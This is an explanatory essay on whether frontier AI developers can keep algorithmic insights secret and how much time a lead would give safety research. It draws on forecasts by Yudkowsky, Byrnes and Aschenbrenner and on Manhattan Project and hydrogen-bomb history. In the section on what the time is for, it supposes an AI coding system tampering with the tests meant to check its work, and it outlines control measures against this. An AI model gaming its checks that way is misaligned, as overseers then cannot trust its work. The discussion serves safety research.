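# Could a leading AI developer keep its key ideas secret, and how much time would that give safety research?

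## What there is to keep secret, and what a lead is

A handful of companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems, and at any given time one is usually somewhat ahead of the rest. Several proposals for making advanced AI safe rely on the leading developer using that head start to test its systems and fix their problems before anyone else could build the same thing. Greenblatt (2025), in *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, sorts such proposals by how much time they would have. Strong international cooperation might allow ten years, and action by the United States government one to three. A company acting alone would have only its lead over competitors, which Greenblatt puts at two to nine months.

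How long a lead lasts depends partly on secrecy, because a rival that learns how the leader did something can skip much of the work. So it matters what a developer would have to hide, and what being "six months ahead" means once the leader stops to do safety work.

### Weights, insights and the knowledge that something works

Developers build AI systems from compute (specialised chips and the electricity to run them), data (the text, images, code and other material a system learns from) and algorithms (the methods for turning compute and data into a working system). *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a study from the research organisation RAND, uses the term "algorithmic insights" for the techniques, methods and design know-how that make AI systems materially better or cheaper. Such insights can substitute for chips. Between 2012 and 2023,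 the compute needed for a language model to reach a fixed level of performance halved about every eight months. At that pace, a developer whose rivals had only year-old methods would get roughly three times as much as they did out of the same hardware.

Training produces a long list of numbers, called the model's weights, which determine how the system responds to input. Anyone who copies the weights can run the finished system immediately, given enough chips. But the file is large. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) puts Kimi-K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI announced in July 2026, at 2.8 trillion weights. At two bytes per weight, that is 5.6 terabytes, which would take about five days to send over an ordinary 100-megabit connection.

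An insight can be much smaller than a model's weights. Stealing the weights means copying them out of the company, which someone might notice, but some of the most valuable ideas in AI can be passed on in conversation. Participants in RAND's workshop said that the attention mechanism of the transformer, the network design behind most of today's language models, could have leaked through an overheard phone call.

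Some insights are too long to memorise. A complete training pipeline, for example, may run to tens of thousands of lines of code. Stolen training recipes are also of little use without the compute, data and engineers to carry them out, as Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out. But for a rival that has those things, an insight can be worth more than a stolen model, because it applies to every later model the rival builds. A rival that had stolen reinforcement learning from human feedback (a way of training models on people's judgements of their answers) before its inventors published it would have gained no model to run, but it would have had an advantage in each one it trained afterwards. Protecting the model file and protecting the ideas are therefore separate problems, and Barnett and Scher (2025) list them that way in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, a research agenda from the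 nonprofit Machine Intelligence Research Institute.

A rival can also gain from learning only that something can be done. Even without the method, it then knows where to put its people and chips, and has much less reason to fear that the effort will come to nothing. According to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), researchers at the company heard a rumour on September 1, 2026 that someone had solved two of the Millennium Prize Problems, a famous set of questions in mathematics. OpenAI had a new and much stronger model in training, and it set groups of AI agents to work on all the problems that were still open. About 88 hours after the first agents started, they had a proof that the equations of fluid flow can break down. The rumour, which traced back to Levent Alpöge of Anthropic and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University, was inaccurate. OpenAI found out afterwards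 that the two had solved a related problem about fluids without viscosity.

This is a clear example only if OpenAI's account is right. Scientific American reported Buckmaster's allegation that rumours of the pair's method had reached the company, which would make the case an ordinary leak of an insight. OpenAI denies that its researchers or agents saw any of the work, though it cannot rule out that de-identified data from the pair's use of its products helped improve its models. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) treats the dispute as a test of whether researchers can safely use AI companies' tools on unpublished discoveries. Even by OpenAI's account, the new model's strength was a reason to try regardless of the rumour, so nobody can tell how much difference the rumour made.

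A developer may reveal this sort of knowledge while trying to be responsible. In April 2026 Anthropic disclosed that an unreleased model, Claude Mythos Preview, had found serious vulnerabilities in widely used software. In *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals*, Ding (2026) starts from that announcement and builds a formal model of a laboratory that can publish verified evidence of a danger but nothing else. In the model, advanced projects produce dangerous findings more often, so a competitor that reads the warning raises its estimate of the laboratory's progress and may bring forward its own next investment. It is unknown whether this happened in April. Anthropic published some benchmark results alongside the warning, which rivals could also have used to judge its progress, and Ding notes that we cannot tell from public records whether OpenAI changed its release schedule.

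### Calendar lag and catch-up time

When people say that one developer is six months ahead of another, they usually mean that the follower is now where the leader was six months ago. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, an economist's paper on agreements to pause AI development, Gan (2026) calls this the calendar lag and distinguishes it from catch-up time, which is how long the leader could pause development and remain ahead. scaling01 makes a similar distinction between a "backward-looking" and a "forward-looking" gap, and explains that people quote the backward-looking gap because the forward-looking one is a forecast that depends on guesses about the follower's compute and talent. But a developer that plans to pause for safety work needs an estimate of the forward-looking gap.

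The two can differ a good deal. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the leader has 160 points of capability and the follower has 100. The leader passed 100 six months ago, so the calendar lag is six months. Both have been gaining 10 points a month. The follower gets 4 of its 10 from its own research and the other 6 from picking up what the leader has already worked out, at a rate of one tenth of the gap per month.

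Now the leader stops. The follower gains 10 points in the first month, as before, which narrows the gap to 50. With less to pick up, it gains 9 points the next month and about 8 the month after. It is still 13 points behind after six months and catches up in the ninth.

If the follower instead bought enough chips for its own research to yield 20 points a month, it would catch up in under three months, even though it was the same six months behind when the leader stopped.

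Gan's figures show a similar spread. In the paper's main scenario, a follower six months behind needs 12 months to catch a halted leader, but only 4.4 months if it has as much compute as the leader. Gan takes the 12 months from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and uses it as an input to the model that produces the 4.4. Neither number is a measurement, but together they suggest that catch-up time can't be inferred from the lag in months alone.

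A lag of a few months can also mean a large gap in capability, particularly if AI systems come to speed up AI research. Researchers call the period in which AI would go from roughly human-level research ability to far beyond it "takeoff". In Gan's scenario, the leader's takeoff lasts 18 months, with about 15 months spent on the first half of the capability gain and 3 on the second. A follower six months behind would not yet be halfway when the leader finished.

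### How a lead ends

Theft and leaks are the most obvious ways for secrets to get out. Model weights can leak. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) notes that the weights of Meta's LLaMA model leaked in March 2023 and that many derivative models followed. Insights can get out through a hacked laptop or a friendly stranger who asks good questions at a conference. A leak can also reveal only that something worked. AI researchers interviewed for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) expected insiders to leak milestones and also mentioned a culture of boasting about capabilities.

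Employees also change jobs, and the law gives their former employer only limited protection. A confidentiality agreement can forbid an engineer to hand over a document, but *Mutually Assured Deregulation* argues that it does not stop the engineer from taking along tacit expertise and a general sense of which methods work. Using much of this knowledge breaches no agreement or law. Someone who has spent a year watching an approach fail will not propose it to a new employer, and that by itself saves the new employer time.

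A rival that can use a company's product can learn about the model without a source inside the company. It can infer parts of the model's design from its answers and speed, or train its own model on those answers to gain some of the same abilities, which is called distillation. How much a rival can learn this way depends on the idea. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues contrast a subtle training trick, which may leave no visible trace, with the concept of a reasoning model (one that works through a problem at length before it answers), which outsiders could spot easily. A developer can prevent this kind of leak by keeping a model for internal use, but it gives up the revenue from releasing it. In the interview study, half of the 20 participants who clearly addressed the question expected companies to keep models capable of AI research internal.

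Publication is the leader's own choice, and companies make it for ordinary reasons: researchers want credit, and customers want evidence.

That leaves independent rediscovery, where a rival finds the same idea on its own. This need not take long, because developers hire from the same universities, read the same published papers and run into the same obstacles. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues count rediscovery as part of an insight's "shelf life", along with the chance that something better makes the insight obsolete, and they think shelf life ranges from weeks to years. Guards, background checks and encryption can't prevent rediscovery, so the most a leader can do is avoid hinting that there is something to find.

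Rediscovery therefore limits how long security can keep an idea secret. If a rival would find the idea on its own after nine months, even perfect security would keep it secret for only nine months. If an employee lets it slip after three months, the secret lasts three months. The lead in capability lasts somewhat longer than the secret, because the rival must still build the idea into a model and train that model. How much longer depends on the chips and engineers the rival has ready.

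### What the time is for

The safety work in question consists of alignment, the effort to make an AI system's aims acceptable, and control, the effort to limit the harm the system can do if they are not. For example, if an AI system that writes software has picked up the habit of tampering with the tests meant to check its work, an alignment researcher would try to find out how training produced the habit and change the training. A control researcher would assume that the habit may persist, deny the system access to the test files, and have something else inspect every change it makes. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), which sets out Google DeepMind's thinking, treats the two as successive lines of defence. Its approach to control borrows from computer security and regards the AI system as an untrusted insider.

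Developers can do a lot of this in advance on weaker systems, but some of it has to wait for the system itself. Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog describes one such procedure, in which developers audit the model while building it, look for the cause of any sign of misalignment, rewind the later stages of training as far as necessary, and try again. Nobody knows beforehand how many rounds that will take. Shah and colleagues add that if AI starts to automate AI research, progress could become so fast that developers have "very little calendar time in which to notice and react".

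Delaying full use of a capability can also help people outside the company. Anthropic restricted access to Mythos Preview in April 2026 while defenders patched vulnerabilities the model had found. OpenAI says it spent six months on safety research, risk assessment and iteration before releasing GPT-4 in 2023.

Researchers disagree sharply about how much time would be enough. *Distillation of the AI2040 alignment roadmap* describes a plan for a company with a lead of one to twelve months, but says that it does not ensure a high degree of safety. Barnett and Scher think that justified confidence could take decades of research, and partly for that reason they prefer an international halt to a race won by a careful developer. A company that "burns" its lead, slowing its capability work to make time for safety, uses up catch-up time every month and has to decide when to speed up again without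 knowing exactly how much is left.

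## The argument that secrecy buys months or a few years

Some researchers think a leading developer can estimate, before the breakthrough, how much of a lead it will be able to use for safety research. They expect a few months, perhaps two or three years, and little more however well the company guards its ideas. Their argument has six steps, and each of them could be wrong.

1. The breakthrough is compact, so someone who understands it could explain it in a conversation or a short document. This is false if the advance consists of hundreds of separate improvements, or lies mostly in training data and in engineers' practised judgement.
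2. Many people have to know it, because building a leading AI system takes a large staff. This is false if a company can divide the work so that only a few people see the whole, or if AI systems do most of the research and there are fewer people to tell.
3. Rivals want the idea and have the means to use it. This is false if they lack the chips, doubt that the approach works or have agreed to hold back.
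4. They get it within months to a few years, through a leak or by finding it themselves. This is false only if security stops the leaks and nobody else is close to the same idea.
5. Making the new system safe takes longer than that. This is false if alignment turns out to be easy, or if AI systems can do the safety research very fast and people have good reason to trust the results.
6. So developers must do much of the safety work before the breakthrough. This doesn't follow if the useful work requires having the new system to study.

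The idea is likely to leak because it is short and widely known inside the company. Even if nobody leaked it, someone else would discover it independently, and it would no longer be secret.

### Yudkowsky's "3 months or 2 years"

Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), gave an early version of the argument in a September 2021 online chat, published as *Discussion with Eliezer Yudkowsky on AGI interventions*. The chat was about artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do roughly the full range of human intellectual work. He thought that even a handful of cooperating projects could not stop someone else from building AGI "3 months or 2 years later", and that nobody would manage to align a sufficiently powerful system in that time.

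He expected ideas to leak because many people would know them. If 150 employees know an idea and every system administrator can read the code, some of them will discuss it over a beer with outsiders present, and people of doubtful loyalty will copy it once a crisis becomes visible. He also worried that companies would start keeping secrets too late. If a company waits until its system is obviously about to reach AGI, almost all the prerequisites will already be public, and the next group will need only three more months of work. So he wanted Google DeepMind to let researchers work in small internal partitions and earn credit for results they never published.

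Yudkowsky's *AGI Ruin* (2022) gives several figures for how long other actors would take to catch up with the leader. In one passage, five others can destroy the world two years after the leader can. In other passages, Facebook's AI laboratory catches up after six months, or an open-source group after a year. The longest interval he mentions is three years. He doesn't derive any of these figures. He expects others to catch up because chips are everywhere and researchers keep improving and publishing algorithms, so weaker and weaker actors can do what once took the leader's resources. Spies could speed this up, but he expects it to happen without them.

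The short interval isn't his main reason for pessimism either. In the 2021 chat, he considered a developer that kept the technology from spreading and had two years to work, and he still thought success would take a miracle. Someone who expects alignment to be easier could accept all his estimates of the interval and still be fairly hopeful.

### Byrnes's breakthrough with few people and few chips

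Steven Byrnes, who works on the safety of AI that would learn the way the human brain does, gives a shorter estimate of the time secrecy buys in *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), starting from an unusual premise. He believes that some other learning algorithm will become superintelligent, but that large language models, the kind of AI behind today's chatbots, never will. By superintelligent he means able to figure things out much better and faster than people in essentially every field. His evidence that such an algorithm exists is the human cortex, which he regards as a more or less uniform learning system of about 100 million repeating units, built from instructions short enough to fit in our genome. Nobody knows how this system works. He guesses that AI of this kind is 5 to 25 years away, but says that nobody knows.

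He estimates that the next steps would take far less compute, research and time than most people expect. Training such a system to human level would take roughly one gaming graphics card and a thousandth of the compute that developers were using on language models in 2022. Once the approach did anything impressive, reaching superintelligence would take 0 to 30 person-years of research. By his account, the forecasting scenario *AI 2027* has millions of person-years going into the same progress. He estimates that at most two years would pass between the new approach seeming irrelevant to AGI and becoming superintelligent. At the low end of his range, this happens within a week, during a single training run.

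Thirty person-years is two years' work for a team of 15. If the work could be split evenly, a large company that learned the idea and put 100 people on it would need less than four months. A shortage of chips wouldn't hold rivals back either. Byrnes thinks tens of thousands of actors around the world would be able to train such a system.

Byrnes sees only one way that people could still decide to go slowly. The algorithms would have to be kept very secret, and one group or consortium would have to be so far ahead that it could use up its lead on step-by-step testing and other safety measures. He thinks this would realistically make takeoff smoother "by months, at best, not years". He says in a footnote that he is describing a possibility and doesn't expect anyone to do it. He gives no calculation for the figure. He is also estimating how far a group would stretch out the takeoff in practice,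 and the secret could hold for longer than that.

In Byrnes's scenario, leaks are less likely but rediscovery is more likely. If so little work is enough, few people need to know the secret, and a team of 15 can keep quiet more easily than a staff of thousands. But the team can't stop others who have the hardware from building on what is already published. Byrnes expects the ideas leading up to the breakthrough to come from researchers who experiment with toy models and publish the results while almost everyone else ignores them. By the time anyone sees a reason for secrecy, there may be only a few person-years of work left to hide. Yudkowsky's worry about closing up too late applies even more here, because nothing looks worth guarding before the breakthrough.

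OpenAI's agents found their proof about fluid flow in 2026, which undercuts Byrnes's expectation a year earlier that language models would remain research aids, comparable to programming tools and search engines, and never become autonomous researchers. A learning algorithm that needs much less compute may still exist. But if rivals can set large numbers of AI agents to look for it, they will probably find it sooner, and keeping it secret will give safety research less time than Byrnes assumed.

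### What his critics said

In the discussion under Byrnes's post, Ryan Greenblatt argued that takeoff would be slower. He reasoned that developers usually get a poor version of a technology before a good one, and that they would combine the poor version with language models, which would keep progress closer to existing trends. He expects someone to automate large parts of AI research on a much bigger cluster more than a year before anyone could train a superintelligence on a gaming card. He also pointed to the board game Go, where he estimates that going from skilled human level to strongly superhuman took perhaps 30 to 300 times as much compute.

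Greenblatt gave about a 3% chance to the extreme case, in which a small team with fewer than 32 high-end chips, or the equivalent, goes from an unimpressive system to superintelligence within two weeks, before any better-resourced group has built powerful AI. He gave about 10% to a less extreme surprise, a sudden jump worth at least two years of ordinary progress at some time before AI can fully automate AI research. If he is right about the hardware, the first developers to use a new idea will need large clusters, and the leader will face a few well-funded rivals instead of tens of thousands of rivals.

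He also remarked that a 30-page guide could explain the core of modern language models, although getting there took many years of research. He meant this as an objection to Byrnes, since it shows that a simple idea can take a long time to work out. But it is close to the worst case for a company trying to keep a secret, because one employee could give away a large advantage, built over years, by leaking a short document.

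Another commenter argued that the brain's algorithm should consist of many innovations that help individually, because natural selection works by small steps that each have to be useful when they arise. If there are 20 such innovations, developers might find a few, build a mediocre AGI, and then spend a long time looking for the rest. Byrnes replied that an AI missing some of the essential parts would do nothing that language models can't already do, so nobody would be impressed until the work was nearly finished. One reader supported him with the example of the steam engine, which engineers developed from cruder machines that worked. Someone who copies a modern engine piece by piece may still have nothing that runs until the last piece is in place.

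A breakthrough with 20 parts would be much easier to keep secret than a breakthrough with only one. If an employee leaked three of the parts, the other 17 would still be secret, unless rivals could use the three to work out where to look for the rest.

### One compact idea or many small ones

Much of the progress in AI so far seems to have come from separate improvements. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in 2025 that leading companies regularly find ways to get more out of their compute. Many of these give a 1.2-fold gain or so, some give a twofold gain, and occasionally one gives a tenfold gain. It takes 13 of the 1.2-fold improvements to make a tenfold gain. An engineer who left knowing three of them would bring the new employer a gain of about 1.7-fold.

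Earlier research had estimated that algorithms made training 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) ran small-scale ablation experiments, which measure what an innovation contributes by removing it, on the key innovations of the period. But these innovations accounted for a factor of less than 10. In MIT FutureTech's *Linkpost on the Origins of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, the same group attributes most of the gains to innovations that help more as the amount of compute increases.

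*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (Byrnes, 2026) identifies two innovations whose benefits grow with scale. One was the switch from an older network design to the transformer, and the other was a 2022 correction to how developers balanced model size against the amount of training data. Suppose the transformer's advantage over the older design is ten times larger at the scale of 2025 than at the scale of 2018. A developer that adopted it in 2018 and then only bought more chips would appear to have made a further tenfold algorithmic gain by 2025, even though it had no new ideas in that time.

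Byrnes takes this as mild support for his own view. He estimates that, apart from the transformer, improvements to the core learning algorithm have multiplied efficiency by about 10 at most since 2018. That would suggest that researchers get most of the way to the limits of the right big idea fairly quickly once they have it. He thinks Amodei's much higher figure double-counts some gains as both better hardware and better algorithms. He also admits that he has never trained a language model and that Amodei knows more about doing so than almost anyone. Companies no longer publish most of what they find, so outsiders can't easily settle the disagreement.

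Even if the big ideas are few, a leading model depends on more than ideas. A recent program called nanochat matches GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, but costs $73 to train, whereas GPT-2 cost roughly $43,000. Byrnes suggests that this factor of 600 might break down into 6 for cheaper hardware, 5 for better learning algorithms, 2.5 for engineering optimisations and 8 for better training data. These are guesses, but the large share for data agrees with Beren Millidge's *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025), which argues, from experience more than from detailed evidence, that much of what forecasters call algorithmic progress is really progress in data.

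The ingredients of a lead spread in different ways. An employee can explain the transformer in conversation but can't reproduce from memory a dataset that a company paid experts to write. To get that data, a rival has to steal the files, pay for its own or distil the finished model. Optimisations for one company's cluster are worth less to a rival with different machines, and less to the company itself when it changes its hardware. The skill of keeping a huge training run going spreads gradually, as the engineers who have it change jobs. So a leader whose advantage comes mostly from data, optimisations and engineering skill will keep some of it after its best idea gets out. This is the strongest reason to think that leads last longer than the argument implies.

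Ideas that work best at large scale are worth little to a thief with few chips, but a well-equipped competitor can take full advantage of them. *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the effects of advanced AI, treats this pattern as moderate evidence that limiting algorithmic progress won't work without also limiting compute.

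Rivals' shortage of chips protects the leader only for a while, because the training compute needed to reach a given level of capability keeps falling. Despite its title, MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* gives an overall estimate that this compute will fall by a factor of about 20 in the coming year, with an 80% confidence interval from 2 to 200. If it fell by a factor of 20 every year, a developer with a twentieth of the compute used to train today's best model could match that model in a year. At a factor of 200, it would take about seven months, and at a factor of 2, more than four years. Almost all proposed estimates of the length of a lead fall within that range.

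### Aschenbrenner's case for locking down the laboratories

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, agrees that key ideas are compact and that the companies are leaking them, but he thinks the companies could stop the leaks. According to *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), his essay *Situational Awareness* (Aschenbrenner, 2024) brought talk of a Manhattan Project for superintelligence into the mainstream. In it, he calls a healthy American lead over China "the necessary buffer that gives us margin to get AI safety right". He thinks a lead of one to two years would let the leader, for example, spend an extra six months on alignment research during the takeoff, but a lead of one to two months would leave no room for safety.

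He thought that stolen ideas could soon be worth more to China than a cluster ten times the size. Yet thousands of people at the American companies had access to the most important secrets, with hardly any background checks or internal barriers, and outsiders could learn things at San Francisco parties or by looking through office windows. Stricter rules might slow research by 10%, which no company would accept while its competitors continued at full speed. But he argued that the country would be much better off accepting that slowdown and keeping its lead than giving the whole lead away.

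His central claim is that only dozens of people at a company truly need the implementation details of a given breakthrough, so the company could vet, separate and monitor them. The AI Futures Project also expects only a small group to be informed. Its *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* predicts that companies will by default keep the existence of AGI secret for some months, and that only leadership, security staff and a few teams in an internal silo will know what the latest systems can do.

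But Aschenbrenner concedes that more people must know the basic high-level idea. The length of the lead then depends largely on how much rivals need the details. If they need the exact recipe, guarding the few dozen people who know it could preserve a long lead. But if rivals' own engineers can work out the rest once they hear that a certain approach works, compartmentalization gains only the time that takes them.

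Aschenbrenner cites quantitative trading firms as proof that private companies can keep secrets that are quick to explain. People in the business told him that they could give away enough in an hour's conversation to wipe out their firm's advantage, yet the firms keep their edge. This is good evidence that pay, contracts and a habit of discretion can stop people from talking. It is weaker evidence about AI companies, because they sell access to their models and competitors can study the answers, while a trading firm doesn't sell the public access to its strategy.

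Aschenbrenner doesn't think ordinary corporate security would be enough once China made theft a top priority. He wants government help, including intense vetting, research offices built to the standard for classified work, and data centres with no connection to outside networks. He describes a race in which American security has to improve faster than Chinese espionage, and he offers as a model the secrecy that physicists reluctantly accepted before the Manhattan Project.

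He forecast that "in the next 12-24 months, we will leak key AGI breakthroughs" to the Chinese Communist Party. That period ended in June 2026. He meant the breakthroughs that would come after simply scaling up language models, with reinforcement learning and synthetic data as the leading candidates. Reinforcement learning did lead to the next large advance, the reasoning models, which OpenAI introduced in September 2024. In January 2025, seven months after the essay, the Chinese company DeepSeek released its own reasoning model and published its training method.

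An important idea of the kind he described did reach China, and sooner than he had predicted, but that doesn't confirm his forecast, which was about leaks. Outsiders can easily spot the concept of a reasoning model, so a capable developer that had seen OpenAI's could have worked out its own version. DeepSeek's release is therefore better evidence for rapid diffusion than for espionage. There may also have been thefts that nobody has disclosed or even noticed, since a developer still has an idea after someone steals it. Until a theft comes to light, the most anyone can say for the forecast is that key ideas did not stay American for long.

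If the companies had followed Aschenbrenner's advice and it had worked perfectly, he hoped for a lead of one to two years. Yudkowsky allowed for two years as well. They disagree about whether that is long enough, which depends much more on how hard alignment is than on how well companies can keep secrets. Aschenbrenner measures the United States' lead over China, but a company that stops to do safety work has to worry about its closest competitor. A two-year lead over China is of little use to it if another American company is two months behind, unless the government makes them both slow down.

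## What earlier technical secrets show

The hydrogen bomb and two discoveries in cryptography are better evidence of how long an idea can stay secret from a capable rival than the Manhattan Project, which people often cite when they argue about secrecy in AI. The Manhattan Project was the American-led effort that built the first atomic bombs during the Second World War. Despite the project's fences, guards and censors, the Soviet Union tested a copy of the American bomb four years later. The Soviet Union had the design throughout those four years but lacked uranium and plutonium, so the delay doesn't show how long the design stayed secret.

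### Los Alamos and its spies

General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, let most workers learn only what their own jobs required. These restrictions were weaker at Los Alamos, the New Mexico laboratory that designed the bombs. According to the Atomic Heritage Foundation, its director, J. Robert Oppenheimer, insisted that scientists had to exchange ideas every week to solve hard problems. Groves complained that the scientists talked too much about the project as a whole. The two men compromised by holding a weekly meeting that scientists could attend but technicians could not.

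Controls on contact with the outside were stricter. The Department of Energy's *Scientists and Security* describes a nine-and-a-half-foot fence around the technical area, with an alarm and 159 floodlights, and a second fence around the whole community. Everyone needed a clearance and a pass. From December 1943 censors read all private mail, and security officers listened to some long-distance calls. Until the autumn of 1944, residents could leave the immediate area only in emergencies. Even so, patrols picked up about thirty documents a week that scientists had failed to lock away.

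The security forces caught no spies at Los Alamos (Alex Wellerstein, *Why spy?*, 2015), but they removed several people at Berkeley and Chicago whom they suspected of passing information. Across the Manhattan Project, counterintelligence agents handled more than 1,500 cases of classified information reaching unauthorised people and about 100 of suspected espionage, according to an official history quoted in the Federation of American Scientists' *WWII Atomic Bomb Project Had More Than 1,500 "Leaks"* (2014).

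Historians now know of four wartime spies at Los Alamos. The most important was Klaus Fuchs, a German physicist and communist who had fled to Britain and offered his services to Soviet intelligence in late 1941. In his 1950 confession, excerpted in The National Archives' *Klaus Fuchs confesses*, he said that at first he had meant only to tell the Russians that work on a bomb was going on. He came to Los Alamos in August 1944 and worked on implosion, which sets off a plutonium bomb by squeezing the metal with explosives. In June 1945, according to Crime Library's *Klaus Fuchs*, he gave his courier, Harry Gold, the main elements of the bomb's design, before the first test on July 16. Los Alamos had made implosion its main line of work only in the summer of 1944, so the central idea stayed secret for less than a year.

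Theodore Hall, a 19-year-old physicist, contacted Soviet intelligence in November 1944. He supplied data on implosion, less detailed than Fuchs's but useful for checking it. A Soviet cable of May 1945 relayed his report on ways to separate uranium isotopes. David Greenglass, an Army machinist who arrived at Los Alamos in the summer of 1944, passed information on implosion through his wife to his brother-in-law, Julius Rosenberg. He also provided a sample of part of the bomb's triggering mechanism. Fuchs, Hall and Greenglass worked there at the same time, and none knew that the others were spying.

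The fourth spy, an Army technician named Oscar Seborer, probably knew a good deal about the bomb's firing circuit. Historians confirmed his role only in 2019. Carr and McGehee (2021), in *The fourth atomic spy*, judge from laboratory records that Fuchs's information was still almost certainly the most useful.

Most of the Manhattan Project's spies volunteered out of political conviction. The Department of Energy's *Espionage and the Manhattan Project* concludes that nobody could realistically have kept them all out, given how many educated Americans sympathised with communism. Groves later told Congress that his security system was mainly meant to stop leaks and indiscretions, not to find disloyal people. He also couldn't be choosy about talent during a war. According to the essay *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance*, fewer than one employee in a thousand spied for the Soviet Union. Together,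 the spies sent Moscow about 10,000 pages of technical material.

The Manhattan Project did keep its secrets from Germany and Japan, whose agents never infiltrated it. German physicists heard rumours and suspected that the Allies were working on a bomb, but learned nothing more. This is weaker evidence for the security system than it looks, because Germany had decided in 1942 against a large effort of its own and had no industry for making the fissile material that a stolen design would have required.

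### Four years to a Soviet bomb

The Soviet Union tested its copy of the plutonium bomb on August 29, 1949, four years and six weeks after the American test.

The Soviet Union had been receiving secrets for much longer. In the autumn of 1941 a British spy passed on a government report that said a bomb was feasible. The historian David Holloway, who interviewed many of the Soviet scientists, said in 2018 that the Soviets didn't act on it at the time because the German army was advancing on Moscow and Lavrentiy Beria, who ran the secret police, suspected a trap (Atomic Heritage Foundation's *David Holloway's Interview*). Igor Kurchatov, the physicist who would lead the Soviet project, first saw the report about a year later. The attempt at secrecy also gave something away, because a young physicist, Georgii Flerov, noticed that British and American papers on nuclear fission had stopped appearing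 and wrote to Stalin in April 1942 to warn him.

Still, the Soviet project employed only about 1,000 people in early 1945, perhaps fewer. Stalin made it a crash programme on August 20, two weeks after an American bomb destroyed Hiroshima. He had known about the American project for years, but he changed his mind when he saw that the bomb worked and how destructive it was.

From then on, the supply of nuclear material limited how fast the Soviet programme could move. Kurchatov had originally promised a bomb for 1947, but the Soviet Union didn't know where its uranium would come from, and Groves was trying to buy up the world's supply. A Soviet team found 100 tons of uranium oxide in a German town, which Kurchatov estimated saved a year in building the first experimental reactor. Engineers later had to shut down the first plutonium production reactor for a year, and the Soviet enrichment plants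 produced no highly enriched uranium until 1951. By that time more than 600,000 people were working on the programme, most of them in mining, prospecting and construction.

The United States tested its first atomic bomb just under three years after it set up the Manhattan Project. The Soviet Union, which was devastated by the war but had the American design, took four years from the start of its crash programme.

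Historians disagree about how much time spies saved the Soviet atomic bomb project. The Department of Energy estimates 12 to 18 months or more, and *The H-Bomb* (Hirsch and Mathews, 1990) estimates one or perhaps two years. Holloway wrote in *Stalin and the Bomb* that the Soviet Union could probably have built a bomb by 1951 or 1952 without any intelligence, which implies a saving of two or three years. Michael Gordin doubts that the intelligence saved any time, because Soviet scientists checked and rechecked everything the spies sent, though he concedes that it spared them much uncertainty. Wellerstein thinks the saving is hard to quantify because the Soviet scientists redid the work themselves.

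Gordin's doubt seems overdone. *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* objects that checking a design is easier than inventing one, and at least one stolen fact would have been very hard for Soviet scientists to discover themselves. Plutonium undergoes spontaneous fission, which rules out using it in the simplest kind of bomb, and they had no samples in which to observe this. But all the figures are judgements, and none comes from a model of how the work would have gone without the stolen information.

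If the leaks saved the Soviet Union between one and three years, perfect security would have given the United States a lead of five to seven years instead of four. Losing nearly every important idea therefore shortened the lead by between a fifth and two-fifths. Much of the remaining four years came from the need for mines, reactors and separation plants.

Ideas and materials were not completely separate, though, because a leaked idea let the Soviet Union get around a shortage of high-grade uranium ore that the United States had deliberately created. The Soviet Union had only low-grade ore at first, which made it slow and expensive to separate enough uranium for a simple bomb. The same ore was good enough for making plutonium, but a plutonium bomb needs implosion, and spies had supplied that idea.

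The United States also gave information away. In August 1945 it published the Smyth Report, an official account of the project, partly to make clear what the project's former employees could and couldn't discuss. Groves believed only the advanced technical details were worth protecting. His critics thought even a general outline would save a rival time, and Gordin thinks they were closer to the truth than he was. Soviet engineers used the report as a checklist of problems to solve.

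American officials had little idea how long their lead in building the atomic bomb would last. Asterisk's *How Long Until Armageddon?* reports estimates of two years, 20 years and never, although the forecasters only had to consider one rival and a technology that the United States had already built. The news that the Soviet Union had tested a bomb shocked almost everyone.

### The hydrogen bomb

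A hydrogen bomb uses an atomic bomb to set off nuclear fusion, and its power has no fixed limit. Edward Teller originally planned to heat the fusion fuel until it burned by itself, but calculations in 1950 showed that this wouldn't work. In early 1951 Teller and the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam thought of compressing the fuel first, and Teller proposed doing so with the radiation from a separate atomic bomb. The United States tested a device built on this principle on November 1, 1952.

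The hydrogen bomb took a great deal of work to engineer, but its principle was short enough to write down. *John Wheeler's H-bomb blues*, in Physics Today, recounts how Wheeler, a physicist, mislaid a document containing the principle soon after the first test.

Soviet physicists first wrote down a similar scheme in January 1954 and decided that spring to use radiation. They tested a bomb on November 22, 1955. The Soviet Union was therefore about three years behind in both having the idea and testing it. It already had atomic bombs and a supply of fusion fuel, so materials no longer added much to the delay. This case is much closer than the atomic bomb to the situation of an AI company that has large data centres but lacks one key idea.

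If the Soviet physicists found the idea themselves, a lead can end within three years without a leak. Several writers have suspected a leak, but Fuchs left Los Alamos in 1946 and knew only Teller's old plan. Hans Bethe, who had led the laboratory's theoretical division, wrote in 1952 that every important point of the 1946 programme had turned out to be wrong. He thought the Soviet Union would have wasted its effort if it had followed Fuchs's information.

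But Fuchs had also worked with the mathematician John von Neumann on a design that used radiation for compression, and he told Soviet intelligence about it in 1948. The historian Gennady Gorelik writes in Scientific American's *The Riddle of the Third Idea* that the physicist Yakov Zeldovich studied the report but did not see what it was good for. Andrei Sakharov, who contributed most to the eventual Soviet design, probably never had access to it.

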